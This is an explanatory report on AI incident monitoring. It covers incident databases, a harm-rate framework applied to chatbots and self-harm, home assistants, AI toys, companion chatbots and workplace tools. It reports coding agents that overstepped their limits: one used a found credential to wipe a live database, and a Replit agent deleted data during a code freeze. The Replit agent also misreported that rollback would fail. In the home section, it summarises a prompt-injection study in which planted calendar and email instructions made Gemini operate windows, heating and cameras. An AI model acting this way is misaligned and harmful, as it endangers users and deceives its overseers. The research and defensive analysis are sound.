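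Driverless cars are one of the few uses of AI with a fairly reliable incident rate, because US rules require companies to report certain crashes. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) count 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 even though the count nearly doubled. They extrapolated the 2025 mileage from industry figures and Waymo's announcements.

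News-based records of the same technology contain far fewer incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found only 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. Reports arrived 170 days late on average, so the most recent months look safer than they were. Abraham and colleagues treated the records as public health agencies treat incomplete disease data, correcting for the delay, dividing incident counts by miles driven and considering the effect of media attention. They still found the statistical models inadequate on their own and recommended that expert panels make the final judgement.

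### Three public databases

Researchers counting AI incidents of every kind mostly use the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs an AI Incident Tracker, which shows trends by type and severity of harm.

| Database | Source | Who selects and sorts the cases | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly news articles that contributors submit | Human editors | Coverage depends on what a small group notices |
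| OECD monitor | An automatic feed of world news | Language models | One event can become several records |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | Language models | It inherits that database's gaps and adds sorting errors |

By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so the number of new incidents could drop if a few of them lost interest. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, its term for events that could plausibly lead to harm. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor groups articles about an event for only four days after it happens, and that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit a year after a death might therefore add a second incident.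 The OECD switched to language models for classification in November 2024 and then began relabelling its older records. Until it finishes, a comparison across that date partly reflects the change in method.

The MIT tracker cannot independently confirm a trend in the AI Incident Database, because it uses the same records. Its severity ratings are also uncertain. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When eight language models assigned the same incidents to the EU AI Act's risk classes, four agreed with the experts' joint answer less often than chance. Better instructions brought the best model to the human level, but MIT developed and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents.

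For an incident to enter any of the three databases, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, keep a record and pass it to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If only half of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would reach the database. A shocking chatbot answer in English is much more likely to get through than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a distinct event to report.

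Another problem is that incident totals depend on what counts as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record however many victims it has. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved whether a failure that recurs or affects many people is one incident or many. OpenAI's sycophantic update, which reached a service with 500 million weekly users, could reasonably be counted either way.

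### From a count to a classification

Mengesha and colleagues try to work with these imperfect sources by comparing two periods. If a database always captures 2% of cases, a doubling of harm still appears as a doubling. Their method has five steps:

1. Write a monitoring question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For the office assistant, it might be: among emails that the assistant sends for small firms (subject) with a file attached (opportunity), how many contain the wrong file (risk event) per year (timeframe)?
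2. Estimate harm and exposure separately for each period. Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, here the emails with attachments.
3. Grade the evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, tier 2 combines partial sources, and tier 3 relies on experts' estimates. In tier 4 the analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result.
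4. Divide the growth in harm by the growth in exposure, which shows whether harm per opportunity rose or fell.
5. Attach an uncertainty factor to each estimate. A factor of 2 means that the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate, with 95% confidence. A computer then draws random values from these ranges many times and records how often each category results.

The categories combine the two trends:

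| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per opportunity rises | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per opportunity falls | Mitigating | Receding |

A case is unclassifiable if the evidence cannot establish both trends. In the computer's draws, a case is also unclassifiable if either trend changes by less than about 5%. The categories show the direction of change but not the amount of harm, so "mitigating" can describe a problem that injures more people every year.

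### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study concerns the number of conversations per year in which US users seek support from conversational AI systems over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025.

The researchers first searched the databases for a minimum figure for harm. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching records for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. The 12 were six individual cases, three safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three composite records, which describe a wider pattern instead of one event. The model estimated the harm in 2025 at between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Almost all of that came from two composites, one about an OpenAI statement on users with signs of suicidal thinking and the other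 about chatbot personas that appeared designed to promote various harms. The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composites, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

No public source counts the conversations themselves, so the main estimates are tier 2. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US weekly users of AI services grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They based this on ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users in the United States and its share of traffic to AI services. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every service and both years. They then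 used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the answers were undesired 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence, because exposure tripled while the share of bad responses fell. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. Most of the unclassifiable share comes from a deliberate penalty for doubt about whether harm per conversation is rising or falling. It falls in about 82% of the random draws and rises in about 14%, and the classifier assigns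 only the difference, about 68%, to the four named categories.

The composite records hardly affect this result because they only set a minimum for the harm estimate, and even 110,025 is far below 4 million. They matter much more to someone who reads the database alone, since including them changes an increase from two conversations to perhaps a few dozen into one of at least 5,000-fold. Under the framework's own search procedure, these records would not establish a trend, because each period needs three full matches and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues note that the database figures at least point in the same direction as their estimate. That is weak support, because one of the large composites concerns an OpenAI disclosure, probably the one that supplied the 0.15%.

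OpenAI's test results matter far more. The harm estimate multiplies the number of conversations by the error rates from those tests, so the finding that conversations became safer comes entirely from the tests. OpenAI chose the test cases to provoke bad answers and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the true numbers of bad responses are probably well below 2.4 million and 4 million. The trend could still be right if the tests overstate error rates equally for every model. OpenAI also separately estimated a 65% reduction in undesired responses as it rolled out its improvements.

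The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on services where the share of bad responses stayed at 60%, the overall share would be about 42%, still lower than in 2024, but users of those services would be no safer. Most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps with invented characters, and an average over all users could hide a rise in risk among them.

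The method could not classify three other questions, about AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. In the cyberattack data, confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Exposure is especially hard to estimate for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not announce their attempts and many failed ones go unreported.

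### Checking incidents against legal duties

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) instead used incident records to look for signs that companies monitor their systems and respond to failures. They compared incidents with provisions of the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

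They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database. Restricting these to relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026 left 1,123, and excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568. Two rounds of manual review removed further cases, including scams and copyright disputes, leaving a final sample of 480. Software then searched the reports for keywords and combined the results with other data, such as who had detected the failure. For each applicable provision, it labelled the incident compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

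| Evidence sought | Framework | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | AI Act, Article 72 | None in 77.1% of incidents |
| Report of a serious incident | AI Act, Article 73 | None in 82.9% of applicable incidents |
| Continuous monitoring | NIST | Present in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or removal | NIST | Present in 57.5% |
| Data protection safeguards | GDPR | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 applicable incidents |
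| Data protection impact assessment | GDPR, Article 35 | Present in 0.4% |

The software marked 47 incidents, or 9.8%, as non-compliant under at least two frameworks. Mumtaz and colleagues emphasize most the contrast between the 24 incidents that internal monitoring detected and the 456 that journalists, users and other outsiders found. Under Article 72, 87.5% of the internally detected incidents were at least partially compliant, compared with 5.3% of those found by outsiders.

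That contrast is partly circular, because the coding for Article 72 used the detection method as evidence of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses failures that companies found and fixed quietly.

The other percentages mainly measure what reporters wrote. A news story about a chatbot's failure rarely mentions the company's monitoring plan, so its omission is poor evidence that no plan exists. The figure for recalls and suspensions is more informative, since reporters are likely to mention that a company withdrew a product. The label "non-compliant" is also misleading for Article 72, which did not yet apply to any of these incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues do not present their coding as a legal judgement and leave a comparison with expert ratings to future research.

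### What companies would have to disclose

Better incident reports would improve only the top half of a rate. The bottom half has to come from the companies that provide and use AI systems. For outsiders to calculate rates, they would need to publish:

- the number of uses each month, in a unit that suits the harm, such as conversations for a chatbot or completed tasks for an agent
- the same figures by country, product, model version and, where the company knows it, users' age group
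- the number of uses in which the harm could arise, such as conversations about self-harm
- the share of bad outcomes in a random sample of real use, with the sample size and the grading rules
- confirmed incidents and near misses, with the dates on which they happened and on which the company found them
- any change in how the company detects or counts them

Only deployers can supply some of this data, such as how many applications each employer ran through a hiring tool and how many bad recommendations staff caught. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends obtaining deployers' audit data and measuring how often a system fails separately from how often its failures cause harm, for example with near-miss logs.

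OpenAI's disclosure on self-harm covers part of the list. It gives the share of weekly users and of messages affected, but reports the 65% improvement without a starting rate. The improvement could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% of responses or from 1% to 0.35%, a large difference across millions of conversations. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026. Privacy is a weaker objection to publishing monthly totals than to sharing logs, because totals don't reveal anyone's conversation unless the groups are very small. Companies may still want to hide usage figures from competitors.

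OpenAI also warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools are still developing. A company that changes its method could grade one month's conversations with both the old and new methods and publish both results, so that others can compare figures from before and after the change.

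## Homes

A home rarely has an administrator, as an office can, to decide what its AI assistant may do, read the alerts and close old accounts. One person sets up the device and then everybody uses it, including children, guests and a partner who never saw the settings. They share one speaker, so the system may not identify who is talking. The microphone picks up arguments and signs of illness as well as requests for music. Updates arrive overnight without anyone in the house requesting or testing them. The EU AI Act places no deployer's duties on people who use an AI system privately, so it does not require anyone in the home to oversee the system.

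Homes therefore rely on default settings for much of what staff would handle in an organisation. If a family never changes the settings, the maker's choices apply to them and to their visitors.

### Voice assistants that control devices

A voice assistant may mishear a request or obey the wrong person. An outsider may also give it orders through prompt injection. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistants. They sent calendar invitations, emails and shared documents containing planted instructions to their own accounts, then asked the assistant ordinary questions, such as what meetings they had. Across 14 scenarios, the planted instructions made the assistant open the windows of a flat, start the boiler, switch lights on and off, stream video of the user and leak information from emails, among other things. The attacker needed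 to know little more than the victim's email address.

The researchers scored each scenario for its likelihood and for its worst financial, operational, safety or privacy effect. Ten of the 14 scored as high risk or worse. They rated the lights and the boiler as high and the windows as critical, and noted that a burglar could get in through an open window.

Google learned of the findings in February 2025. By June it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. It reported extensive internal testing but gave no figures in its statement. Nassi and colleagues estimate that a set of defences they recommend would cut every risk to medium or lower. They based this estimate on rescoring how hard an attack would be and did not test attacks on a repaired assistant. The models date from early 2025, so the study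 is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work now. It is better evidence that a stranger's message can make an assistant operate a window if the assistant has access to both the window and an inbox.

Someone at home would notice the window opening but probably wouldn't know why, and a family on holiday wouldn't notice at all. Only Google could repair the assistant. The family could disconnect the window, but Nassi and colleagues argue that makers should not rely on users to do this, because most are not security experts.

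### Defaults for lights, heating and a door lock

Here is one set of defaults for an assistant that controls lights, heating and a front-door lock. The defaults sort actions by how reversible and how damaging they are, as the office assistant's permissions do.

| Request | May the assistant act alone? | When must an adult confirm? | Guests and children | Without the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
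| Switch lights | Yes | Never | May ask | Wall switches work |
| Set the heating | Yes, from 17 to 22 °C | Outside that range | May ask within the range | The thermostat keeps to its last schedule |
| Lock the door | Yes | Never | May ask | The key works, and the door opens from inside |
| Unlock the door | No | Every time, on a phone | Guests use a code that expires; a child's request goes to an adult | The key and codes work, and the bolt stays where it was |
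| Add a user or change these rules | No | Every time, with a password | May not ask | The change waits |

Confirmation happens on a phone because a voice is poor proof of identity. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), child safety groups found listings for toys that could copy a family member's voice.

The table needs one more rule, for requests that may not come from the family. Once the assistant has read an email, an invitation or a web page, it should ask for approval before it operates any device in the same conversation. Nassi and colleagues recommend a similar restriction. Under this rule, an adult would occasionally have to tap a phone to turn on a lamp. If the assistant asked about every request, though, the adults would learn to approve without looking, as many of Anthropic's testers did.

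The assistant should also tell the adults what it has done and offer to reverse it. Reversal works well for a lamp, but it comes too late for an open window if someone has already climbed in.

An update should leave all these settings unchanged, and any new ability should be off by default. A family can check the main settings in five minutes. One person stands outside a closed window and asks the system to open the door, a child asks it to set the temperature to 28 °C, and an adult unplugs the router and tries the key in the door. It makes sense to repeat these checks after an update, though the maker may not announce updates.

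### AI toys

A parent in the next room may never learn that an AI toy had a bad conversation with a child. By contrast, "if a toy breaks, we know it right away," said Teresa Murray of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, in ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*. Most of what the public knows about AI toys comes from outsiders who bought and tested them.

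Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) picked four toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* but could test only three, because the fourth could not stay online long enough to function (Data Privacy + Security Insider). One toy discussed sexual topics at length and brought up new ones unprompted, and two sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season* (Straight Arrow News) reports that none let parents limit how long a child played.

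The worst conversations came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the company FoloToy. A day after the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's rules, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. By December 2025 Kumma was back on sale and no longer explained how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). When PIRG tested seven toys in November 2026, Kumma ended inappropriate conversations even in longer chats.

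Alilo, which makes a plastic bunny marketed for children as young as three, had also heard from PIRG in 2025 and promised a rigorous review. In 2026 the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again. A stuffed panda from GoLabs also gave such answers and listed ten places to look for knives. The filters on both toys weakened as conversations went on. Kumma's improvement suggests that makers can fix this kind of fault, so Alilo can't easily blame its failure on the limits of the technology.

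Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* (2026) reports that all seven toys told testers where to find dangerous household items, though only two explained how to light a match. Saying that batteries are in a drawer is less alarming than the panda's list. The testers were also adults looking for bad answers, so the results show what the toys can say but not how often a child would hear it.

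A parent's quick check of an AI toy is unreliable because the toy may respond differently later. In WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*, the Alilo bunny refused to say where the matches were, then answered a similar question another time. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested three other toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that the organisation advises against such toys for children under five and urges "extreme caution" for those aged 6 to 13.

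Better filters will not solve every problem. According to SoylentNews (2026), University of Cambridge researchers watched children play with Gabbo, a toy from Curio, and one girl told it that she loved it. Gabbo did not talk about drugs, but it handled turn-taking badly, which interrupted the children's play.

AI toys are hard to fix partly because several companies share control of each one. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) explains that one company may make the body, another supply the model, and a third connect them, while the brand owner chooses the personality and a hosting firm installs updates. The model's supplier may not know about the toy. *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (da Costa, 2026) reports PIRG's finding that major AI companies asked toy developers for only an email address and a credit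 card. Parents cannot change a toy's model, though they can switch the toy off.

Until 1 January 2031, a new California law bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot. It defines a toy as any physical product for play by children under 16. Makers cannot comply by adding filters or parental controls. *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026) exempts plain voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship with the user. It does not require anyone to recall or maintain toys that families already own. More than 155 groups and experts have asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales, warn past buyers and offer refunds, which would reach some of those families.

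### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot can encourage self-harm, reinforce a delusion or make a lonely person more dependent on it. The user may be the person least able to notice the harm, and relatives usually do not see the conversation. The provider is therefore often the only other party that could detect the harm, and the only one that can change the system.

Some people use ChatGPT, a general assistant, as a companion. OpenAI estimated that in October 2025, 0.07% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts that at 560,000 people. According to Dataconomy, 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the same share showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. These groups may overlap.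 OpenAI chose the definitions and did the counting, and the figures leave out people who hide their distress.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that in the company's tests, which used deliberately difficult cases, the share of answers that followed its rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI had also begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer, and planned to let users name a trusted contact. People may be attached to what a repair like this changes, so there is good reason to introduce it gradually and explain it.

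California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, makes some of this compulsory. An operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available, must tell users that the chatbot is not human if they could reasonably think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret unless they also publish how many people used the chatbot. People injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

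In September 2026, California replaced the duties towards minors with a stricter statute, Adam's Law. For operators that admit users under 18, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these defaults, which only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not carry memories of earlier conversations into new ones, with some exceptions from age 16.
- It sends no push notifications.
- One session lasts no more than an hour, and a day's use no more than two.

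If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay on, which suits a home without an administrator because the child is protected even if nobody acts. The operator must also assess the risks to children before it releases a substantially modified chatbot, accept incident reports from third parties, and test whether parents and children can find the controls. Independent audits begin in January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws* (2026).

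The changeover looks badly timed. Californian statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but the new default settings and crisis procedures do not start until 1 July 2027. For the six months between, operators appear to have neither the old duty to remind children nor the new duties that replace it. Adults can also become dependent on a chatbot, but they keep only the general protections of SB 243.

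### Household robots

A household robot can have the same problems as an assistant or a toy, and it also moves. It might knock over a toddler, spill something hot, or film a room it was only supposed to clean. The family will notice a collision at once and may be able to free a jammed wheel, but they may not notice that the robot has taken a photograph. PIRG's researchers found that the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, took pictures of one of them unexpectedly, even in a "Minor Mode" that Ropet claims prevents new photos. Only the maker can fix this, because the safeguard is part of the robot's software. A sliding cover over the lens would block the camera even when the software fails.

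For the same reason, limits on speed and force belong in simple controls that the language model cannot change, and the robot should also have a physical stop button. If the connection drops, the robot should stop safely. A robot with hands could turn the front door handle even if the assistant has no permission to use the lock, so the default rule has to forbid opening the door to strangers by any means.

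The support for these safeguards comes more from reasoning than from trials. The consumer tests covered toys and robots that talk to children, so they reveal little about machines that lift and carry. Nassi and colleagues mention humanoid robots as a reason to take planted instructions seriously, but they did not test one.

### When the maker ends support

All four products depend on a company that keeps paying for servers and engineers. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets a minimum for part of that work, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. According to the text at SpringLex (2024), makers of connected products must deal with security flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The period should be longer if people can reasonably expect to use the product for longer, and each security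 update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, according to Sorena AI's guide to the Act.

If a maker supports a door lock for five years and a family keeps it for 12, nobody has to repair flaws found in the last seven. Someone who resets the lock in year eight can still reinstall old updates, but these do not fix a flaw that an attacker finds in year nine. The support duty covers only security, so it does not stop a toy from becoming ruder or guarantee that its chatbot will keep running.

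An AI product can also fail when a supplier retires its model. According to its packaging, Alilo's bunny uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Once that model is gone, the company has to switch to another and retest the toy, or the bunny will stop talking. A bankrupt maker will not do this work. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but users are still left with toys and locks that the maker will not repair.

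Buyers should check when support for a device ends and which features work without the maker's servers. Once support ends, the family can disconnect the door lock from the assistant and use a key again. They can control the lamps and heating with the switches and thermostat. Before giving away a toy or robot, the family should delete its recordings, close the account and reset the device.

### Watching for danger in family life

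Parents could detect some of these harms by reading everything a child says to a chatbot. A teenager who knows a parent is reading may stop confiding in the chatbot, which could be good or bad, or may move to a service that nobody monitors. Automatic alerts reveal less, but most would probably be false, because explicit signs of suicidal planning are rare. Each false alert could expose a private conversation to a parent.

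According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier draft of Adam's Law would have required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of a covered harm, including severe emotional harm and invasions of privacy. The final text applies to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and requires the operator either to notify the parent or to give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline. The operator must not notify the parent if that could put the child in serious danger, and it must tell the child about any notice it sends. This is a better compromise, since a child may have good reason to fear a parent. But it relies heavily on the operator's judgement of what is imminent, and a mistake could lead to a child's death.

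The law requires operators to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in some cases, including after a child's death. Investigators need that evidence, but it is some of the most intimate data a company can hold. That need does not justify storing ordinary family conversations in the same way. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the Ropet pet and a talking rocket from Curio listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, so they could hear visitors who had not agreed to be listened to.

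Adults can also use a home system to watch each other. A front-door log helps after a burglary, but it also lets one partner check when the other came home. A reasonable default would store the log in the home for 30 days, show every adult the same entries, and send the maker a recording only when someone in the family reports a fault.

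## Workplaces

An employer can do much of what a family cannot, such as appointing an administrator, keeping logs and testing updates before staff receive them. How much these measures help depends on who is harmed when a system fails. When workers use an AI system as a tool, such as a coding agent or an office assistant, a failure harms the firm and its customers, and the workers often notice it first. Employers also use AI systems to sort job applications, allocate shifts or rate performance. If one of these systems wrongly rejects an applicant, the harm falls on the applicant, who may not know that software was involved, while the recruiter sees a shortlist that looks reasonable.

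### A coding agent that deleted a live database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live data its customers depended on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

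The agent had been working in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to send a command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, such tokens had broad permissions across environments, so one found during work on the test copy also worked on the live system. Railway's system required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both in nine seconds.

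Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS was down for 30 hours and began rebuilding what it could by hand. Some of its customers could not run their businesses without the software. Railway later recovered the database and said, in an account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, that PocketOS got all its data back.

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind. Deletions sent through the programming interface took effect immediately, because customers' automated installation scripts rely on commands running at once. This was defensible when a programmer had written and tested every step of a script, but the same interface became more dangerous once agents began sending commands that nobody had planned. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended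 the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

Railway had an earlier warning. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS failure. An employee replied, accurately, that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website. But the employee treated a dangerous default as the customer's misunderstanding.

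The new 48-hour delay would not have saved everyone's data. If an agent deletes a little-used archive on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before anybody is at work. A firm therefore also needs a backup that the agent cannot access with its credentials, and should practise restoring it. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, and on this evidence he was right, because a tired programmer with the same token could have done the same damage.

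An agent can also give bad advice on how to recover from an emergency. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback also reverses database changes. After the incident, Replit separated development databases from production ones by default and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

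### Tools the employer does not know about

PocketOS at least knew which agent it was using, but many employers don't know which AI tools their staff use. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, a survey of 31,000 people, 78% of those who used AI at work had brought their own tools. The survey is old, and Microsoft has an interest in a high number because it sells an approved alternative. Still, the practice is easy to understand, since a chatbot on a private account is free, takes a minute to set up and requires no permission.

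An employer cannot log employees' use of unapproved AI tools, limit the tools' access or test their updates. If a private chatbot gives an accountant the wrong tax rate, the error appears in the firm's records as the accountant's own. The employer may be able to tell from network records that somebody visited a chatbot's website, but usually not what they typed, and it can see neither if the person used a phone on a mobile connection. An unapproved coding agent is riskier than a chatbot because it may find credentials stored on the laptop.

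A workplace ban on AI tools has limited reach. Bloomberg's *Samsung Bans Staff's AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) reports that Samsung barred these tools from its own devices and networks after staff uploaded sensitive code to ChatGPT. On personal devices, it could only ask staff not to enter company information.

An employer is more likely to learn about unapproved AI use if it offers an approved tool about as good as the ones staff already use, and surveys them anonymously about what they use and why. If half the sales team reports translating contracts with a private chatbot, the firm learns that it needs a translation tool. It also helps to promise not to punish staff who report a mistake within a day or so, while the firm can still change a password or warn a client. In a Microsoft survey, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most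 important tasks, so threats would probably make them even less open.

### Checking a hiring tool over time

With a hiring tool, nobody inside the firm may notice a failure, so the employer has to go looking for it. The usual first check compares selection rates, the share of applicants from each group who get through. Suppose the tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is

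(20/100) ÷ (30/100) ≈ 0.67

US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. The threshold is a guideline, not the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

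The ratio ignores sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, a tool that treated both alike would still produce a gap of ten points or more in over a tenth of samples. With 1,000 in each group, chance would be a very poor explanation for a gap that size. A large employer's tool can also pass despite a gap far too wide to be chance. If it selects 3,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 2,500 of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes, even though it selected 500 fewer people from the second group.

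The ratio also does not show why the rates differ. The tool may be penalising something irrelevant, such as a gap in employment, or one group may have had fewer applicants with a licence that the job requires. A tool that picks people at random could have a ratio of 1, so the ratio does not show whether the people selected could do the work. It leaves out people who saw the advertisement and decided not to apply.

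To follow a tool over time, the employer records the version, the cut-off score and how many people from each group applied, passed the tool's screening, got an interview and got the job. Keeping the stages separate shows whether a gap between groups comes from the software or from the recruiters. The ratio of the lower group's selection rate to the higher group's varies by chance from quarter to quarter. If both groups have a true selection rate of 30% and each supplies 100 applicants a quarter, the ratio will fall below 0.8 in roughly three out of ten quarters. The employer should therefore combine several quarters in which the version and cut-off stayed the same, and look for a gap that lasts.

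When the supplier updates a hiring tool, the employer can run recent applications through both versions and read the ones whose results changed. Recruiters should also grade a random sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the scores. This is laborious, but it is one of the few ways to find good candidates the tool rejects, since the firm never sees them work.

### What New York's audits found

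New York City has required a version of this check since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Audits compare groups by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups, so an employer can keep using a tool after publishing a very poor result.

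Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports, up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, and all the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex. An audit with many groups has many chances to produce a low ratio, so this is weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds.

Missing data could make the true picture much worse or somewhat better. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move the results. If *x* applicants of unknown background all belonged to one group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

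selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

If 50 applicants of unknown background are added to the group with 20 selected out of 100, its selection rate could be from 20/150 (13%) to 70/150 (47%). The other group's rate is 30%, so the ratio could be as low as 0.44 or as high as 1.56. On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme. When they instead distributed the missing applicants in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

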